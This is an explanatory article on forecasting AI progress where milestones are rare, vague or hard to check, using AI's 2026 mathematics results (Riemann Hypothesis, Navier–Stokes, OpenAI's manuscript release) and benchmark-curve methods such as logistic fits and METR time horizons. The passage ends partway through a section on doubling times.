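# Forecasting AI progress in fields where verifiable milestones are scarce

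## The parts of a forecast and the three ways a milestone can be missing

Forecasting AI progress means estimating when AI systems will reach a stated level of ability, or how likely they are to reach it by a given date. Most forecasts start from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare systems. The forecaster plots the best scores over time and extends the curve to a target. This is harder in scientific research and other fields where the important events happen rarely, are hard to define or take experts months to confirm. These fields have few verifiable milestones, which are events that would show that an AI system has reached a stated level in the field.

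Forecasters can learn most from mathematical research. Computers can check its proofs, but its great problems are solved perhaps once in a generation. In November 2026, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, proved the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

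### Four parts of a forecast

A forecast of AI progress has four parts. The first is an outcome, the event or quantity being predicted. The second is a resolution rule, the written test somebody later uses to settle the question as yes, no or a number. The third is a record of past values, or of past events of the same kind. The forecast also needs an assumption that links the record to the outcome, for example that a score will keep rising as fast as it did over the past two years.

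Costa (2026) reaches a similar list in a different way in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*. Costa argues that a dated forecast needs a defined target, a threshold, comparable observations, and a variable against which to track progress (time, or the computing power used for training). Costa tried to build such a forecast from public data on 62 AI systems but could not. Only seven systems had both an estimate of training compute and a published time horizon, which measures how long a task a system can complete, so any curve relating the two would have been based on seven points.

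The easy case is a score on a fixed test, such as whether any system will score at least 90% on a certain 400-question test by the end of next year. The outcome is clear, but the resolution rule takes more care than one might expect, because a score depends on the version of the test, the instructions given to the model, the computing budget and the judge who marks the answers. Costa includes all four in the definition of a measurement. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes instructions for writing such questions, which require a title, a background note, resolution criteria, a definition of every relevant term and a source that is certain to exist on the closing date. A question that relies on a report by "Gartner, McKinsey, or similar" fails because such a report might not appear.

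Once the rule has settled a question, anyone can grade the forecast. A common grade is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25 either way. For comparison, Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* cites a study in which experts predicting slow-moving political variables 25 years ahead scored 0.07.

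The remaining part of a forecast is the linking assumption, which can be wrong even in the easy case. If the best score on the test went from 50% to 60% to 70% in successive years, a straight line reaches 100% three years later and an impossible 110% the year after that. The forecaster has to choose another curve, and three data points are too few to determine which one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment that Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023 with benchmarks such as MATH, a set of competition problems. AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in past tournaments) both underestimated progress, and the true results fell far out in the upper tail of their predictions. They had a clear outcome, a firm rule and a public record, but their assumption about the speed of progress was wrong.

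Benchmarks also become less useful over time. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably distinguish the top models and those models are near the highest score the test seems to allow. By this measure, nearly half of 60 widely used language-model benchmarks showed saturation. If the top models have similar scores well below that maximum, the paper calls this stagnation instead, and a later kind of model may separate the scores again.

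The distinction matters to a forecaster, but the index that Akhtar and colleagues compute does not capture it. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap, call the result R, and take exp(−R²). A value near 1 means the leaders are indistinguishable. On a 400-question test with a best score of 95% and a fifth-best of 93%, their formula gives about 0.93. With scores of 5% and 3%, it gives about 0.90, which falls in the same top band, even though there is little room left to improve on the first test and progress has barely begun on the second. Akhtar and colleagues warn that a cluster of low scores does not mean that anyone has solved the task.

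### Taking the parts away

When success is rare, forecasters have little past record to use. According to Mint's *OpenAI says it has solved a millennium prize problem*, seven of the deepest open questions in mathematics became the Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, with $1 million offered for each. By the start of 2026, mathematicians had solved only the Poincaré conjecture. A forecaster would normally begin with the base rate, which is how often similar events have happened in the past, but here the rate depends on which solvers are included. Counting all solvers gives one success in a quarter of a century, and counting only AI systems gives none. Neither rate gave much reason to expect the events of 2026, when OpenAI claimed in September to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann Hypothesis was solved in November.

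An empty record also makes it hard to tell good forecasters from bad ones. Sempere's example is a catastrophe with a 2% chance each year. It happens once in fifty years on average, and until it does, people who say zero have a better record than people who correctly say 2%. Even afterwards, the scores hardly differ. Over fifty years with one catastrophe, forecasting 2% every year gives a total Brier score of 0.98, while forecasting zero gives 1.00.

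The usual remedy is to ask about smaller, more frequent events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, with a running count of who was right. This gives forecasters a track record, but it also assumes that progress on the small events is evidence about the large one.

When success is hard to specify, a forecast lacks a clear outcome and, as a result, most of its other parts. Nobody can write a resolution rule for an event that has no agreed description, or collect past values of a quantity that has no definition. For example, Sempere's collaborator Misha Yagudin knew of at least five working definitions of "human-level AGI" (artificial general intelligence, very roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work). Question writers can leave the wording loose and accept that forecasters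 will answer somewhat different questions, or they can spend a great deal of effort on precision. Sempere likes neither option. The think tank CSET has tried an intermediate course, which is to ask several overlapping questions and combine the answers into an index. This takes more work, and somebody still has to decide which questions belong in the index.

When success is hard to check, a long record of milestones may still be wrong. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems, which are questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that "open" on his site means only that he personally knows of no solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that he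 had missed. This was useful, but anyone who had recorded ten new proofs in a forecasting record that day would have had to remove them all.

Unreported failures are as much of a problem as false successes. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Tao (2026) complains that companies and researchers announce successes but not failures, and that they often leave out the number of attempts, the amount of human help and the computing cost. Without the number of attempts, readers can't calculate a success rate. OpenAI did better in October 2026, when it published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model and said that it had posed the model roughly 4,000 problems. Those numbers give a rate of about 18%, but the true rate could be higher or lower. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI chose which results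 were significant enough to publish, the manuscripts form only 372 groups of related results, and some proofs without a formal check may contain errors.

The forecaster supplies the linking assumption, so a shortage of milestones never removes it. The forecast depends more on this assumption as the other parts weaken, and almost entirely on it when the record is empty.

### Where mathematical research stands

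A checker is the program, human expert or other AI model that decides whether an answer counts as correct. Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, is an unusually good checker for mathematics. According to its creator, Leonardo de Moura, mathematicians write definitions and proofs in the same language, and a small trusted core called the kernel checks them. To prove that the square of an odd number is odd, for example, the user defines "odd", states the theorem, and applies permitted steps until nothing is left to prove. The kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms. Lean has had bugs, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, but programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them.

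Checking a proof by machine saves a lot of labour. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 129 pages and took months to verify, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis ran to 17 million lines, and volunteers certified it in about a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, says they had to establish that the formal statement was the right one, that the code compiled, that the theorem it proved was exactly that statement, and that the proof was valid. Programs could do most of this, but people had to check that the formal statement was right, because no program can decide whether a line of code means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann Hypothesis. Experts had already vetted this statement, which was part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library, but a new theory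 with new definitions would not come with a vetted statement.

The checker covers only part of mathematical research. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) divides research into choosing the questions that will shape a field, developing the theories and definitions needed to approach them, and finding answers and proving them correct. The project gives AI systems unpublished research questions and tests only the last of these. The paper treats the other two as important as well, noting that Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture became possible only after William Thurston had found a new way to think about geometric objects and Richard Hamilton had invented a process for deforming them.

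In mathematics, proving answers is the part of the work with an agreed outcome. How often it happens depends on the size of the question, since mathematicians prove lemmas (small supporting results) all the time and famous conjectures hardly ever. Even small questions suitable for testing are scarce. Abouzaid and colleagues estimate that a typical mathematician might pose and answer only a few a year, and they declined to call their first ten a benchmark. Checking proofs written in ordinary prose also takes considerable expert work. The project recruited 30 expert referees to grade 39 solutions to its second set of ten problems.

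The other two stages of research have no agreed outcome. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) say in *First Proof Second Batch* that they have no concrete proposal for an experiment to measure whether an AI system can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions. A forecaster could in principle adopt a rule, such as counting a theory as a success once it enters the standard textbooks. Tao regards this absorption into the settled body of a subject as the most valuable stage of the process, and also the slowest. A forecaster using the rule might wait decades for the first result.

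A milestone can still be vague when the proof is beyond dispute. Anthropic's Claude agents wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who has led a human effort to do the same since 2024, compiled the code himself and still said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. The Riemann proof was new, whereas Fermat's Last Theorem had been proved before, but the Oxford mathematician James Maynard observed that no human yet fully understands it, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The milestone "an AI system helps to prove a great conjecture" has therefore been reached, but it is still an open question whether "an AI system advances human understanding of the primes"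 has been.

### Three other fields

In other fields, milestones are rare, vague and hard to check to different degrees. The entries below are rough judgements, and specialists would want to qualify most of them.

| Field and milestone | Rare? | Vague? | Hard to check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: proof of a stated conjecture | Only for major conjectures | No | Little, if the proof is in Lean |
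| Mathematics: a fruitful new theory | Yes | Yes | Yes, its worth emerges over years |
| AI research: a better training method | Small gains no, lasting ideas yes | Partly | Moderately, it takes repeated and costly runs |
| Laboratory biology: a treatment with a stated effect | Yes | Little | Yes, it takes slow experiments and trials |
| Philosophy: the settlement of an old question | Yes | Yes | Yes, philosophers disagree about what would settle it |

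AI research resembles mathematics in that a program can check whether a new method raised a score, but the score is a stand-in for the ability people care about, and a method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. Biology is nearly the reverse of theory building in mathematics, because everyone can agree in advance on what a treatment should do but then wait years to learn whether it works. Costa credits RE-Bench and PaperBench, which test AI research work, with realistic long tasks, human baselines and detailed marking schemes. Costa also says that LifeSciBench can represent applied work in the life sciences better than general tests do, provided that its users control for who or what judges the answers. Philosophy is the hardest field in the table to forecast. A benchmark could measure how well a system summarises or criticises arguments, but it is hard to say what record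 would bear on the question in the table.

### Solving tasks and automating a field

An AI system can solve some of the tasks in a field without being close to automating the field. Automation would require AI systems to do all of the field's work, including choosing the tasks, reliably and at an affordable cost, without the people who do it now. Tao writes the claim about AI in mathematics as a template: some tools, at some expense and with some human supervision, will accomplish some research tasks in some fields, with some success rate and at some level of quality. Depending on how each "some" is filled in, the claim can range from modest success on particular tasks to something close to the automation of research.

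Published results hold under specific conditions, but readers tend to overstate them. In the second First Proof set, four AI systems together produced passing solutions to seven of ten problems. All ten problems came from human mathematicians who had already found them worth asking and knew a proof of at most eight pages, so the result does not show that AI does 70% of mathematical research. Success in one field also cannot be assumed to carry over to another without further argument. Understanding AI raises the possibility that the ability behind the Riemann proof does not extend far beyond abstract domains such as mathematics and coding, but leaves the question open, which seems right on present evidence.

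Automation is also the harder of the two to define. Sempere notes that a restaurant owner who wants to automate would design a menu and service to suit the machines, rather than copy the existing restaurant with machines in place of cooks. Similarly, portable music players gave people another way to hear music without automating concert halls. A question about the share of today's work that machines will do can therefore miss the change it was meant to measure. The same could happen in mathematics if AI systems produce many proofs and mathematicians turn to explaining them, a shift of emphasis that Tao recommends. The share of theorems proved by machine would then approach 100% even though the field still had many mathematicians.

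## What AI systems did in mathematics from 2024 to November 2026

Most of AI's record in mathematics dates from the second half of 2026. In 2024 the best systems were still solving competition problems set for school pupils. Between May and November 2026 they answered questions that professional mathematicians had failed to answer for decades. The table lists the main events and their status in early December 2026.

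| Date | Result | Standing in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Google DeepMind reaches silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Paper in *Nature*, November 2025 |
| July 2025 | OpenAI reaches gold-medal standard | OpenAI's own test, with outside graders |
| October 2025 | Erdős problem 707, with AI-written Lean code | Settled |
| May 2026 | OpenAI model refutes the unit distance conjecture | Reported as settled |
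| July 2026 | Claude finds a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in higher dimensions | Reported as settled |
| 8 September 2026 | OpenAI agents find a singularity in the Navier–Stokes equations | Lean proof exists, prize review outstanding |
| 6 October 2026 | OpenAI releases 722 manuscripts | Partly checked, three withdrawn |
| 20 November 2026 | Levent Alpöge and Claude prove the Riemann Hypothesis | Lean proof certified, prize undecided |
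| 20 November 2026 | Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announce a stronger Navier–Stokes result | Announced |

### From competitions to open problems

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems a year for the world's strongest school-age mathematicians. DeepMind achieved a silver-medal performance in 2024, according to the timeline of Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean. A year later, an unreleased OpenAI language model solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 out of 42 points. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold*, the model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions without internet access or other software, and three former olympiad winners graded its written proofs. OpenAI did not disclose the cost. Olympiad organisers already know the answers to the problems, so these medals were only weak evidence of AI's ability to do mathematical research.

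AI's work on Erdős problem 707 was an early step beyond competitions. Lean FRO's timeline dates the problem's resolution to October 2025, the same month as the mistaken announcement about ten Erdős problems, and describes the Lean proof as "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI model wrote the code from a person's instructions. AI can safely be credited with writing the formal proof, but not with finding the argument.

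In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and he conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n. The Princeton mathematician Noga Alon called Erdős's question "arguably the best known problem" in discrete geometry, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*.

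The Jacobian conjecture states that if a polynomial map's Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches volume near each point, is the same non-zero number everywhere, then another polynomial map undoes it. In July Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that Claude had found a counterexample in higher dimensions. Such a counterexample is easy to check, because anyone can compute the determinant and verify that two different inputs give the same output. Smithsonian Magazine treats the conjecture as disproved.

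In August OpenAI said that an internal version of its Astra model had solved ten major open problems. Anthropic published a more modest result that month, but it is more useful to a forecaster because it came from a failed attempt to prove the Riemann Hypothesis. The hypothesis states that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from a well-understood set, have real part exactly 1/2. In the attempt, a research version of Claude raised the share of zeros known to satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%.

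Scientific American reports that Claude tried 650 ideas that did not work, with 60 subordinate agents checking its approaches, while the people in charge did little more than encourage it. James Maynard saw no way to get from these approaches to a proof of the full hypothesis. Even proving it for 100% of the zeros would not have been enough, because exceptions can make up 0% of infinitely many zeros and still make the hypothesis false. Maynard may well have been right about those approaches, and the proof that arrived three months later used a different one.

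### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid with viscosity, or internal friction. Mathematicians had long asked whether a flow that starts smoothly must stay smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives an example in which a fluid starts at rest, a smooth outside force acts on it, and a shrinking vortex inside it speeds up without limit in a finite time, while the fluid's energy stays finite. The official problem has four versions, two with an outside force and two without, so a forecasting question about "solving Navier–Stokes" has to specify which ones count.

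The agents built on a great deal of human mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) traces the approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who combine infinitely many well-behaved solutions, or layers, into one that develops a singularity. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the combined force was rough, and the prize problem requires a smooth one. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called the two men the heroes of the story.

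OpenAI's staff also steered the agents a good deal. On 1 September they began assigning groups of agents to every open Millennium problem, with separate groups for the versions of Navier–Stokes that would count as a proof and those that would count as a disproof. They also assigned some easier problems, including a singularity question for the Euler equations with no outside force, which about 100 agents solved in roughly 50 hours. The staff then moved agents off the other Millennium problems, gave them the Euler solution, and used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to pass the most useful ideas between groups. When a further-trained version of the model became available, they switched the agents to it.

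The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents. It reached its proof 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version. The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion output tokens (the fragments of words a language model produces). Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the computing cost several million dollars.

The 88 hours may understate the human contribution. Alpöge and Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had used several AI models, including OpenAI's, to prove that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth outside force. They announced their result 12 hours before OpenAI did. OpenAI admits rumours of their work prompted its effort. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI focused on outside forces only after learning of the pair's work. OpenAI says neither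 its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release, though it cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. If Buckmaster is right, OpenAI began with a valuable hint about which version of the problem to attack.

Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute described the problem as "apparently" solved. OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the institute's prize money. Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?* cites a BBC report from early December that researchers had less confidence in this proof than in the Riemann proof. One reason given was the complaint that OpenAI had relied on earlier work more than it acknowledged. That complaint is about credit, so the theorem could still be correct. Understanding AI describes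 Alpöge and Buckmaster's result of 20 November as stronger than OpenAI's but does not explain in what respect.

### The October release

Sources disagree about the size of OpenAI's October release, partly because they count different things. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in 372 families, where a family may contain several proofs or consequences of one discovery. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error in a proof, leaving 719, and revised fourteen others. The News International's *AI makes hundreds of math breakthroughs* counts 377 new results. Understanding AI reported 706 "significant results" in November without giving a source. Later withdrawals or a different way of counting could explain that number. A forecast that will be settled using this release should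 specify a dated version of the repository and whether manuscripts or families count.

The 18% success rate calculated earlier is based on manuscripts. Counting families instead gives about 9%, which is closer to what a forecaster wants to know.

OpenAI staff apparently steered the model much less here than on Navier–Stokes. Most results came from one fixed procedure and used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI said nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but it did not release the prompts. Andrew Sutherland of MIT advised treating this claim as unverified until other people can use the model and replicate the results, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. His doubt is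 about how the results were produced, which a valid Lean proof would not show.

International Business Times lists, among the claimed results, a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how well fast algorithms can approximate hard problems, and an answer to the free group factor problem, which had been open since the 1940s. The release also includes the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann Hypothesis which states that no zero of the zeta function has a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously excluded zeros only from a region that became thinner further up the critical strip. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote that a human who had done this would have won an instant Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

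According to The News International, a claimed proof of part of the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, another Millennium problem, holds only under specific conditions. About 42% of the main results had a formal proof shortly after the release. OpenAI had consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians on how to publish the material, but the group did not endorse the results and called publication a first step.

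### The Riemann Hypothesis

The proof that Alpöge released on 20 November began with a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, who found a new proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics, where the objects behave much like whole numbers. Stepanov's argument uses differentiation, and there is no obvious way to differentiate whole numbers. Alpöge says that he guided the work towards a substitute, a chain of transformations called theta lifts, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be, which was √X for a sum of length X. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thezvi quotes this account and reports that Alpöge's timeline runs from a related OpenAI result on 6 October to the proof of a more general hypothesis on 16 November. The work took about six weeks and may have drawn on the OpenAI result.

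Alpöge chose the problem and the general approach, and then, in his words, Claude "far outpaced" him. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he admits he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. Steven Strogatz of Cornell University compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. No specific cost has emerged, although Globes mentions estimates that AI companies are spending tens of millions of dollars on computing for such problems.

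According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Alpöge also claims a proof of the generalised hypothesis, which covers a wider family of functions and which Jonathan Keating of Oxford considers "vastly more important". In their joint statement, the Lean groups certified only the classical version, so the two claims belong in separate entries.

By December no journal had published a complete account that people could read. Several outlets reported that Claude's written version was more than 250,000 pages long, but International Business Times says that Alpöge apologised for a joke about that figure, so it should not be recorded. The Clay Institute had not decided whether to award the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, pointed out that the rules predate AI, according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*.

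A second proof, by a human, may follow, but Alessandro Masullo's unfinished 940-page draft does not yet count as one. Masullo had worked for almost 12 years, without AI, on a broader version of the Riemann hypothesis than the one Alpöge claims. Alpöge's announcement led Masullo's colleagues to release the draft the same day. Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* reports that on page 522 he had left himself a note to state and prove the main theorems. Within about eight hours, several people had used AI models to find problems in the draft. His former supervisor, Brian Conrad of Stanford, considered the proof credible and without major gaps, according to a newspaper report quoted by Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, but Masullo said the draft was not fit for submission.

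### Successes without a count of attempts

AI companies choose which problems to attempt and which results to announce. In September, for example, OpenAI said that an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. The company did not name the problems, and mathematicians objected that they could not check the claim. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, the advisory group later urged companies to publish results promptly, disclose the model, prompts and computing used, and avoid turning breakthroughs into marketing.

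The choice of problems can distort the record. If companies try many famous problems and publicise only the ones their systems solve, readers will overestimate how easily AI could solve a famous problem named in advance. Thezvi argues that this concern doesn't apply to the Riemann Hypothesis, because people had singled it out for years as a warning sign of powerful AI. This is a good argument, and it makes the Riemann proof better evidence of general mathematical ability than any of the summer's results.

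It does not help with the second distortion, which comes from leaving out failed attempts. A forecaster who divides successes by announcements will get a success rate near 100%. Anthropic's August attempt on the hypothesis failed. OpenAI's September effort covered every open Millennium problem, so it must have included the hypothesis, and OpenAI announced no proof. That makes at least three known attempts with one success, although OpenAI cut its attempt short when it moved its agents to Navier–Stokes. The number of approaches Alpöge and Claude abandoned in the autumn is unknown. OpenAI's September effort used about 300 billion output tokens, more than half of them on problems other than Navier–Stokes.

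### Answers, theories and questions

Almost every result in this record answers a question that a human had already stated. The famous questions came from Erdős, Riemann and the Clay Institute. Claude's August result is the closest to an exception because it came from an attempt on a different problem, but mathematicians had already been trying for decades to raise the share of zeros.

It is harder to say whether the record contains any new theory. Keating says mathematicians who analyzed OpenAI's quasi-Riemann proof found many familiar ideas that nobody had managed to combine. He thinks the Riemann proof uses "completely different ingredients". Early reviewers say its core idea carries methods from the Weil conjectures over to the whole numbers. The Weil conjectures are a set of results about equations in the simpler setting where Stepanov worked. In March Tao had said that a proof would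 need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. If the early reviewers are right, the proof looks more like a new connection. Maynard says it is too early to tell how much of the proof is new theory and how much is existing technique.

Mathematicians disagree about what these results mean for their subject. In 2000 Alain Connes called the Millennium problems "totally inaccessible to computers" (Mint, *AI’s mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory*), which nobody can say now. Bridson thinks a new era is beginning and expects similar effects in other sciences. Eugenia Cheng says the Riemann proof is not mathematics. She compares it to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, which would be a great achievement in helicopter technology but would have nothing to do with mountaineering. Further proofs would not answer her objection, because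 it rests on a view of what mathematics is for.

Yu Deng and Jacob Tsimerman, who both won Fields Medals in July 2026, disagree about how much of mathematics AI will take over, a question that evidence could settle. Deng expects people to keep supplying new theories and frameworks while AI works out the technical details. Tsimerman, who was joining OpenAI's safety team, expects AI to become "robustly superhuman" very soon at what professional mathematicians do. When Understanding AI suggested that AI might never be good at building theories, he replied that people had said the same about mathematics in general, and then about research once AI could do contest problems. Both predictions failed, which is a reason to distrust the next one, though it isn't evidence that AI can build theories. Deng's division of labour fits most of the record so far. The Riemann proof could be the first clear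 exception, but mathematicians have yet to work out what is in it.

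## Extending benchmark curves

Forecasters can extend a curve of benchmark scores because new scores come out with almost every new model, whereas the mathematical results of 2026 were single events with no curve to extend. FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest of four levels in a mathematics benchmark by the research organisation Epoch AI, is a good example because it went from nearly unsolved to nearly solved in fourteen months. When it started in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best AI system solved about 5% of them. The best score was 48% in May 2026 and 97.6% in September.

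### Straight lines and logistic curves

The simplest forecast is a straight line, score = a + bt, where t is time, a is the starting score and b is the gain per month. The best Tier 4 score rose 43 percentage points in the ten months to May 2026, or 4.3 points a month. At that pace, it would reach 65% in September. The line passes 100% around May 2027.

Forecasters often prefer a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and stays between 0% and 100%. Its formula is p = σ(a + bt), where p is the score as a fraction and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Rearranging gives ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + bt. The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score, so the curve becomes a straight line when plotted in log-odds. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, and each increase of 1 in log-odds multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7.

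| Date | Best Tier 4 score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | about 5% | −2.94 |
| May 2026 | 48% | −0.08 |
| September 2026 | 97.6% | +3.71 |

Between July and May the log-odds rose by 2.86, or 0.286 a month. At that rate they would reach about 1.07 after four more months, and σ(1.07) is about 74%. This is closer than the straight line's 65% but still far too low. The logistic forecast puts the best system at 97.6% in June 2027, nine months later than it actually reached that score.

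Two points are a weak basis for any curve. A line always fits two points exactly, so a forecaster could not have seen from the data that the shape was wrong. The points are also noisy. Treating each score as an independent random sample of 50 similar problems gives a 95% range for September of roughly 53% to 88%, before allowing for any change in the pace of progress.

The September score lies above even that range, but it comes from a different set of problems. Epoch AI found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected version in June 2026, in which Tier 4 has 43 problems instead of 50. If the correction only removed seven problems that the May system had failed, the system's 24 correct answers would be 56% of the new set, and the same method would predict about 81% for September. Repairs to wrong reference answers could raise the May score further. A forecaster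 has to rerun the older systems on the corrected problems to get a clean trend.

### One scale for many benchmarks

Few benchmarks last long enough to provide a lengthy record, so *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) joins many short records together. It uses the formula score = σ(α(C − D)), where C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope for how sharply scores on that benchmark respond to capability. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%.

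Ho and colleagues fitted the formula by least squares to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that never took the same test can be compared if other models' scores connect their tests. The scores determine only relative positions, because adding the same number to every C and D leaves every prediction unchanged, so they set the difficulty of one older benchmark, WinoGrande, at 0 and its slope at 1. GPT-4 is at 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 is at 2.65.

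The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. To forecast a benchmark score, one extends that trend and puts the resulting capability into the formula. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 3.2 and a slope of 2, GPT-5 would score σ(2 × (2.65 − 3.2)), or 25%. A model one year further along the trend would score 50%, and a model two years further along would score 75%.

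Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version of this scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the index's anchors are Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Other projects have built similar scales. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science research tasks, counts ten points for each unit of log-odds and defines a task's difficulty as the level at which an AI agent passes it half the time.

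All these scales reduce ability to a single number, which can hide a model's strengths and weaknesses in particular fields. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on a coding benchmark than its overall capability predicted, while several Claude models scored lower than predicted on a benchmark that used images. If a company put extra effort into mathematics, a forecast of its models' mathematical ability based on the general index would be too low, and the index would show little sign of the error.

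### The time-horizon method

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. The shortest, such as picking out a shell script from four file names, take seconds. One eight-hour task is to speed up a program that tests financial trades. Skilled people attempted most of the tasks, and the length of each of these is the geometric mean of their successful times. Researchers estimated the other lengths.

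Each AI model then attempted every task about eight times, and Kwa and colleagues recorded each attempt as a pass or a fail. For each model they fitted the curve

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t)),

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, and the fit chooses h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The slope β shows how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

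The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. In a post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the horizon at success rate p as h(1/p − 1)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon. For a model with a 50% horizon of one hour and a β of 0.86, the predicted success rate on a four-hour task is 23%, and the 80% horizon is 12 minutes. This fivefold gap between the two horizons is typical, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

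The last step is to fit a straight line to ln h against the models' release dates. If ln h rises by b per day, the horizon doubles every ln 2/b days. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days for 2019 to 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. They extended the line to a horizon of 167 hours, about a month of human work, and got a central estimate of mid-2029.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though people often take it for the time an AI system can work on its own. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A 50% success rate is an average over tasks of a given length, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results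 on the rest.

### How the start date changes the forecast

The doubling time depends heavily on the year in which the forecaster starts the trend line. In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, a larger set of 228 tasks, and reported doubling times for three starting years. The last two columns below are calculated from those figures. The dates are projected from Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025 with an estimated horizon of 320 minutes.

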